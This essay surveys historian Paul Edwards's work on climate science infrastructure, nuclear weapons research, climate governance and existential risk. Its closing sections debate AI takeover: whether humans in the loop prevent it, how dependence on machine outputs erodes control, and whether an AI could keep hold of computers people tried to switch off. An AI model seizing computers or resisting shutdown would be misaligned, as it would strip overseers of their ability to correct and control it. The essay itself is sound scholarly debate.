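*Changing the Atmosphere* (2001), which Edwards edited with Clark Miller, a scholar of science policy, argues that climate science and global governance shaped each other. For most people, "climate" had meant the usual weather of a place. Computer models represented it as one system covering the Earth, which required data from every country. Governments set up international bodies to collect those data, and these bodies later made it seem natural to treat warming as a problem for the whole world. Edwards calls this process infrastructural globalism. His main example is the World Weather Watch, a network for sharing observations and forecasts that governments launched in the 1960s, encouraged by the Cold War and the promise of satellites.

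The history of the IPCC fits this account. Pearce and Mahony (2023) trace the panel's origins to dissatisfaction with a small, underfunded advisory group set up in 1986, which was arguably too far from policymaking to be effective. After complicated negotiations between the American government and the World Meteorological Organization, the IPCC replaced this group as the main source of advice. In their view, its creation reinforced the new idea of climate as a global system, which decades of research had already prepared the way for.

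The geographer David Demeritt was more critical in *The Construction of Global Warming* (2001), arguing that the global framing of the science and the technocratic management of the climate had strengthened each other, and that the result was politically fragile. In *Epistemic geographies of climate change*, Mahony and Hulme add that "global" knowledge comes from particular places and shows the influence of exploration and colonialism. Edwards partly concedes this, regretting that *A Vast Machine* may exaggerate the role of the United States.

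The general thesis is hard to test because any science and institution that develop together will seem to have shaped each other. It is most convincing where a political decision clearly changed what scientists could measure, as with weather satellites.

### Nuclear weapons research

Some tools of climate science came from work on nuclear weapons. Edwards (2012) traces several connections between the two fields in *Entangled histories*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

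The most direct link between climate models and nuclear weapons research is mathematical. Shock waves and weather systems both involve fluids in motion, and their equations are too hard to solve exactly. Researchers instead divide space into cells and calculate what happens in each cell in short time steps. The first global climate models used numerical methods very similar to those of the weapons designers. The mathematician John von Neumann worked on the atomic bomb and then promoted computer weather forecasting, which scientists first tried in 1950 on ENIAC, a computer built for the US Army.

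Military agencies paid for much of this because weather affects almost every part of a battle, especially in the air. In *The World in a Machine*, Edwards describes a "mutual orientation" in which scientists interested their sponsors in new technology and the sponsors interested the scientists in military uses. The funding was often only loosely tied to military results, much as it had been at MIT.

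Fallout from nuclear tests also helped scientists learn how air moves around the world, because monitoring networks tracked its spread. By following radioactive carbon from the tests into the oceans and living things, they could learn what happens to the carbon dioxide from burning fuel. *Nuclear weapons' surprising contribution to climate science* (2012) recounts that successors to these networks, including the test-ban treaty organisation's system, monitored the radioactive plume after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

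After the Cold War, the American weapons laboratories turned their supercomputers and their experience with huge data sets to climate change. According to a press release about the article, carried by Space Daily, this new purpose also strengthened the laboratories' case for funding.

Edwards concludes that scientists would know much less about the atmosphere without the nuclear weapons programmes. This is very plausible for what they learned from radioactive carbon, which the tests supplied in large quantities. It is less certain for the models. Meteorologists had thought of calculating the weather numerically decades earlier and gave up only because it took too long by hand, so computers built for other purposes might have revived the idea.

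Climate models, in turn, influenced what people knew about nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s, scientists used them to study nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if burning cities sent enough soot into the upper atmosphere to block sunlight. Harvests could fail even in countries that no bomb had hit. Edwards argues that without climate models, political leaders would not have understood the full extent of what nuclear weapons could do to humans and other species. Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004), which Edwards recommends, describes how war planners left fire out of their estimates of damage.

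Scientists disagreed about how severe the cooling would be. Schneider and Starley Thompson argued in 1986 that "nuclear autumn" might be a better description than "nuclear winter". The severity depends heavily on how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere, which climate models take as an input. Scientists can partly test the forecasts against volcanic eruptions and large wildfires, but they can't compare them with an actual nuclear war. Edwards's best argument for climate models, that scientists have checked them against a long record of observations, therefore supports predictions of nuclear winter less strongly than predictions of global warming.

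### How infrastructures grow and become hard to change

The weather network grew in much the same way as railways and electricity. *Understanding Infrastructure* (Edwards, Jackson and colleagues, 2007), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, describes the common pattern, drawing largely on the historian Thomas Hughes's work on electric power.

An infrastructure usually starts as a system under central control. Thomas Edison, for example, sold a complete lighting service, including generators and cables as well as bulbs. Others copy the system elsewhere and adapt it to local conditions, which produces many incompatible versions. Occasionally one version replaces the others. More often somebody invents a gateway, a device or standard that connects them, such as the machine that converted alternating current to direct current or the standard shipping container. Systems then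 join into networks and networks into webs, and coordination replaces central control. National weather services are such networks, and the World Weather Watch is a web that connects them. The process typically takes 40 to 50 years.

By then the infrastructure is hard to change because of path dependence, which means that earlier choices make some later choices easier and others harder. People have learned to use it, companies have built on it, and switching means persuading many others to switch. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which takes about 100 hours to learn. Some economists doubt that such cases are inefficient, since nobody can know what would have happened with a different keyboard. Workshop participants also stressed that path dependence has benefits, because progress builds on what already exists. The pattern comes mostly from infrastructures that succeeded, so it is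 a poor guide to how many fail.

Edwards has since applied these ideas to the climate problem. In a 2020 lecture, summarised in Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Paul Edwards on Infrastructure, Time, and Risk in Climate Science and Politics*, he said that the "temporal commitments" behind infrastructure shape how much people come to depend on it. *Space, Time, Mass* (Edwards, 2025) treats all human technology as a "technosphere" that takes in energy and materials much as the biosphere does.

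### Threats to climate observation

The infrastructure behind climate science is hard to replace, but it can be easy to damage. In a podcast interview, Edwards discussed the first Trump administration's attacks on climate data and peer review. The second Trump administration has gone further. In 2025 the US National Weather Service reduced or suspended balloon launches at several stations because it was short of staff. The White House also proposed abolishing the research office of the service's parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, but Congress kept funding the office in the budget it passed in January 2026. In December 2025 the administration announced that it would break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, where Edwards did some of his research for *A Vast Machine*.

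Nobody can take a missed measurement later. A reanalysis will still show a temperature for that place and hour, but the value will come from the model, with fewer observations to correct it, and someone using the finished map may not notice the gap. Other countries' observations help limit the harm, because weather services share data and no single government controls the whole observing network.

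## Edwards on existential risk, from climate change to AI

Most of what Edwards has taught about human extinction concerns dangers other than AI. *Preventing Human Extinction* (Edwards and Luby 2020), the spring 2020 syllabus for THINK 65, covered four threats that could cause extinction or near-extinction within a century: pandemics, nuclear war, environmental destruction and AI. Each threat had two lectures. Edwards taught the ones on nuclear war and the environment, and Luby taught the ones on pandemics and AI, although Edwards had been writing about AI since 1985.

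Edwards's nuclear lectures covered deterrence, arms control and nuclear winter, and students read a long timeline of wars that almost started by accident. For the environment, he used "planetary boundaries", estimated limits to how far people can safely disturb the Earth's systems. These include the climate, fresh water, phosphorus and ocean acidity.

Luby's AI lectures began with killer robots and the Chinese government's use of AI, then covered whether a machine can have goals and how it might become far more intelligent than people. His outline listed the "limited opportunity to learn from experience" with such a machine. People can learn from a flood, but they might not get a second attempt at superintelligence, which is a large part of the case for acting early.

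Both men taught students why people find these subjects hard to think about. In the 2020 Stanford News article *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord*, Edwards said that humans are built to respond instinctively to immediate threats, and that terrifying possibilities can immobilise them. For that reason, the course never discussed a problem without discussing solutions.

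### Wicked problems and silver buckshot

Edwards analysed all four threats as wicked problems, a concept that the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber made famous in 1973. A wicked problem has no agreed definition and no final solution, and every attempt to solve it changes it. Some people, for example, see climate change as a shortage of clean technology, while others see it as a matter of consumption or justice. When the United States required biofuel in petrol, farmers grew more maize for fuel, which put pressure on food prices and gave farmers a reason to defend the rule.

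His students also read a 2012 article by Kelly Levin and colleagues on "super wicked" problems, which have four more features. Time is running out, the people trying to solve the problem are also causing it, no central authority is strong enough to deal with it, and governments favour the present over the future. Levin and colleagues recommended using path dependence deliberately, by starting with small policies that become harder to abandon as more people come to rely on them. The syllabus describes these policies as levers that are "easy to pull, hard to reverse".

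Edwards and Luby taught "silver buckshot", meaning many partial remedies used together, instead of a silver bullet, or single cure. Luby told Stanford News that films encourage people to expect a single cure, because most popular films are about heroes. For climate change, students read about the ten solutions ranked highest by the research group Project Drawdown, with a warning that they were "probably not what you think".

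Edwards gives more weight to some responses to climate change than to others. In June 2020 he told The Stanford Daily that enormous changes in behaviour during the pandemic had cut global carbon dioxide emissions by only 5–8%. He concluded that voluntary changes in behaviour would not be enough without changes in infrastructure. The figure supports his conclusion fairly well, since people who stayed at home still got their heat and electricity from the same power stations.

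The buckshot approach suits climate change better than some of the other threats. Every tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air reduces warming a little, so partial remedies add up. With nuclear war or rogue AI, a single failure might be catastrophic. Several safeguards can still help. If three each fail one time in ten, independently of each other, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But safeguards often share a weakness, such as relying on the same faulty screen, and then the chance of all three failing may be close to one in ten.

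### Is climate change ungovernable?

Edwards made his main argument about climate as a danger to civilisation in *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?* (Edwards, 2023), a paper for SERI's 2023 conference. He concluded that present forms of climate governance will probably fail to prevent catastrophic warming. A longer version with the same title appeared in the London Review of International Law (Edwards, 2024).

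He begins with the possibility that the climate is very sensitive. Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's sixth assessment, which Edwards helped to write, gives a best estimate of 3°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. For carbon dioxide alone, the eventual warming is roughly:

warming = S × log₂(C / 280)

Here S is the sensitivity, C is the concentration in parts per million, and 280 is the preindustrial concentration. C is now about 430. If it stayed there, the Earth would eventually warm by about 1.9°C with a sensitivity of 3°C, or about 3.1°C with a sensitivity of 5°C.

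Tipping points could make this worse, because beyond them part of the climate system keeps changing by itself. For example, a melting ice sheet loses height, so its surface sits in warmer air and melts faster. Edwards argues that if climate sensitivity is high, the pledges countries had made under the 2015 Paris Agreement are not enough, even if every country keeps them.

He doubts that they will. "Policy is always reversible", he writes, and big emitters have already reversed theirs. Australia, for instance, introduced a carbon price in 2012 and abolished it two years later. Fossil-fuel infrastructure is much harder to reverse because of path dependence. A coal plant can run for 40 years, and its owners, workers and customers all have reasons to keep it open.

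Climate policy also depends on decisions in many jurisdictions. A national government may promise to cut emissions while a county refuses permission for a wind farm. Finally, Edwards expects AI and social media to amplify climate denial and misdirection, which would make reversals more likely.

In the 2024 version he names three ways governance fails. "Incantatory ungovernance" means declaring broad goals such as "net zero" without a mechanism for reaching them. "De-governance" means reversing policies or failing to enforce them, and "anti-governance" includes denial and greenwashing. The vocabulary has precedents. Aykut, Morena and Foyer (2020), in *‘Incantatory’ governance*, analysed the Paris Agreement as partly a performance, and Humphreys (2020), in *Ungoverning the climate*, described four kinds of climate "ungovernance".

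Edwards is less consistent about dates. In 2023 he discussed catastrophe within two or three centuries, but the journal version refers to potentially catastrophic outcomes within a few decades. The conclusion also depends on what counts as catastrophic. WISER's *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?* (2024), which announced a talk at the Johannesburg institute he has since joined, uses the term for warming of "3°C or even much more". Civilisation could probably survive the lower end of that range, though with great losses.

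### Policy reversals and cheap solar power

Events since 2025 have confirmed his prediction about policy. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement for the second time. In July Congress cut back most of the clean-energy tax credits it had passed in 2022. In January 2026 the administration announced it would also leave the UN climate convention and the IPCC. A month later it repealed the official finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for federal limits on those gases.

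Trump had campaigned against climate policy since 2016, so these reversals did not depend much on AI. The premise about AI and denial may be true, but it adds little to the argument.

They may also matter less for the temperature than Edwards's argument suggests. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimated that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would add about 0.1°C. The report put warming this century at about 2.8°C under current policies and 2.3–2.5°C if countries fully carried out their pledges. These are central estimates, so warming could get close to 3°C without a very high climate sensitivity, though Edwards would have to assume one to argue for warming far beyond that.

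The evidence on energy is mixed. Fossil-fuel use reached a record in 2024, even though renewable energy is often cheaper. Columbia Law School's *New Book Explores the Need for Climate-Compatible Infrastructure Development* attributes this partly to infrastructure that locks in fossil-fuel use. But in the first half of 2025, the world got more electricity from renewables than from coal for the first time, according to the energy think tank Ember.

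Edwards called progress in renewables "a hopeful note" in 2023. A year later he went further and concluded that the most effective climate "policy" is infrastructural change. The American reversals support this, since Congress could end a tax credit but the solar panels people had already bought with it kept working. If built infrastructure outlasts governments, path dependence will increasingly favour clean energy too. Emissions could then fall even if climate governance remains poor, so his pessimism about governance would be a weaker reason for pessimism about warming.

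Having many jurisdictions can likewise both help and hinder climate action. California can keep its climate laws when the federal government abandons its own. In one of the readings for THINK 65, the economist Elinor Ostrom argued that action at many levels can achieve a good deal before there is a global agreement.

The international talks also support Edwards. Outrage + Optimism's *Podcast Episodes* lists an episode on the first week of the COP31 talks in Antalya, in November 2026, titled "Overshoot looms. The G7 stayed home." More than 92,000 people had registered. "Overshoot" means warming beyond 1.5°C, the more ambitious Paris target. In *Acting on Earth system tipping points*, Milkoreit, Yamineva and colleagues (2025) also expected the world to pass 1.5°C soon and argued that tipping points require new kinds of governance.

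### Catastrophe and extinction

Even if Edwards is right about all this, a catastrophe is not the same as extinction, and a collapse from which humanity recovered would not be existential. He raised the question of whether climate change is an existential risk in an April 2024 talk, announced in CISAC's *Is Climate Change an Existential Risk?* (2024). He called "civilization-threatening" climate change a genuine possibility within the coming century and suggested that researchers underestimate how tipping points might interact.

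The philosopher Toby Ord ranks the risks very differently. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change, the same from nuclear war, and 1 in 10 from AI with goals that conflict with ours. These are rough personal judgements. An interviewer in Metacast's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* reminded Ord that the book had called the case for AI risk "clearly speculative".

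Edwards and Ord partly answer different questions. Climate change is much more likely than rogue AI to do serious harm, because it is already doing so. But an unlikely catastrophe can still be the larger existential risk if its damage would be total.

Climate change might also contribute to extinction through the chains of events that SERI's 2023 conference examined, and Ord allows for these too. But they cannot by themselves raise the risk from climate change to the level Ord gives for AI. If climate change doubled his figure for nuclear war, the result would be 1 in 500, still far below his 1 in 10 for AI. To rank climate change above AI as an existential risk, Edwards has to reject Ord's estimate for AI.

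### What Edwards said about AI in 2023

Edwards discussed his students' views of AI in a July 2023 Washington Post report on AI safety at American universities, which the Anchorage Daily News also carried. Edwards, who considers himself "an apocalypse guy", had expected his students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and weapons that kill without a human decision, problems he calls "ultraserious". Some were more interested in the possibility of AI becoming as intelligent as people and destroying humanity.

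Asked in 2023 whether AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity, Edwards answered, "Not happening." He said there were too many humans in the loop, and would be for "20 or 30 years". The newspaper reported that he still saw "things such as climate change" as a bigger threat than rogue AI. That wording is the reporter's, and it leaves unclear how Edwards would rank nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

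He also criticised how the AI safety movement tests its ideas. Much of the discussion took place in online forums, where writers revised their posts in response to comments. Edwards found the writing very readable but thought the process bypassed expert review. He called it an "alternate universe" that cut out the academic world. He had made much the same complaint about climate blogs.

ChatGPT and later models had nevertheless convinced him that there should be room for AI safety work. He was pleased that a postdoctoral fellow would soon teach AI alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend, as "a regular Stanford class". The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* later listed an introduction to AI safety offered through STS, the programme Edwards directed until recently.

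### Replies from Luby and the AI safety side

Luby has long taken rogue AI more seriously. In a 2019 lecture, reported in Stanford University's *What's likely to cause human extinction*, he said that AI need not turn evil to threaten humanity, only competent. His example was a machine with orders to make as many paperclips as possible that turns every living thing into paperclips. By 2023 he had rearranged his AI lessons to help students see the imminent risks, and he told the Post that nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be concerned. (EA is effective altruism.)

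In the same report, Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, which paid for much of SERI's work, responded to the charge of neglecting present harms. He said that algorithmic racism and rogue AI have the same root, because in both cases a system does not behave as its programmers intended. He added that Open Philanthropy concentrated on speculative risks partly because few others did, and that pandemics had also seemed theoretical until the coronavirus. Levine's explanation fits a biased mortgage program well enough, but not surveillance or autonomous weapons, which are dangerous even when they work as intended.

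The philosopher Huw Price gives a better reply to "not happening" in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), where he argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. An aircraft engineer, for example, must show more than that a wing will probably stay on. By this standard, Edwards would have to show that a takeover is extremely unlikely. "Too many humans in the loop" is a reason to doubt that a takeover will happen, but it is hardly enough to show this.

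His dates are also open to challenge. In an interview from the Carnegie Endowment, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares called the timing very hard to predict. He compared predicting it to watching early primates, clever in some ways and foolish in others, and trying to say when they would be able to build a civilisation. This counts against any confident forecast, whether of 20 or 30 years or of two or three.

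Edwards's own historical work supports another objection. During Igloo White, the bombing operation in Laos, people were in the loop throughout, but they saw only what the computers showed them. A person who depends on a machine for information may approve its decisions without controlling them.

### His forecast since 2023

Edwards does not seem to have publicly revised his forecast. Heatwave's undated podcast interview with him, *Is the bigger threat nuclear war or climate crisis?*, is directly relevant, but its published description leaves out his answer. He mentioned AI as a source of climate denial in the September 2023 paper, and his May 2026 talk in Turin was about military AI. Both subjects belong with the harms he had called ultraserious.

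Other scholars have since defended a similar position. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a separate species. They expect its largest effects to take decades because organisations change slowly.

Public debate has moved the other way. The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) reported in October that AI had quickly become a leading topic of global conversation. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, called for fear and aggressive regulation in The Nation, which had published Edwards's first article on military AI. Ball still dissents in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, blaming the AI industry for the story that AI could destroy humanity. The blogger nescio13 (2026), in *Existential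 Risks in an Age of Science*, finds it odd that people alarmed by warming and people alarmed by AI form almost separate groups with little to say to each other. Edwards and Luby's course was one place where the two groups met.

The loop has changed since 2023, when most people used ChatGPT to answer one question at a time. Developers now also run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing and testing code. A person sets the task and checks the result. So far, Edwards is right that people remain involved. But he also assumed that their involvement would prevent a takeover, and that becomes less certain as they do less of the work and spend more time checking it.

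Still, Edwards was answering a question about control of all the computers needed to end humanity, and an agent that writes code for a supervisor is very far from having that control. Nobody knows whether AI systems could also keep control of computers they had taken over once people noticed and began switching machines off.

Some researchers who build and study these systems are much less confident than Edwards that people will stay in control. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, sees a substantial risk of an AI takeover. The computer scientist David Krueger, who helped set up a British government institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, considers the technology an underappreciated threat to civilisation, according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. Both know these systems far better than Edwards does, but their warnings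 are also forecasts. Nobody can confirm Edwards's forecast before 2043, though an AI takeover could disprove it sooner.
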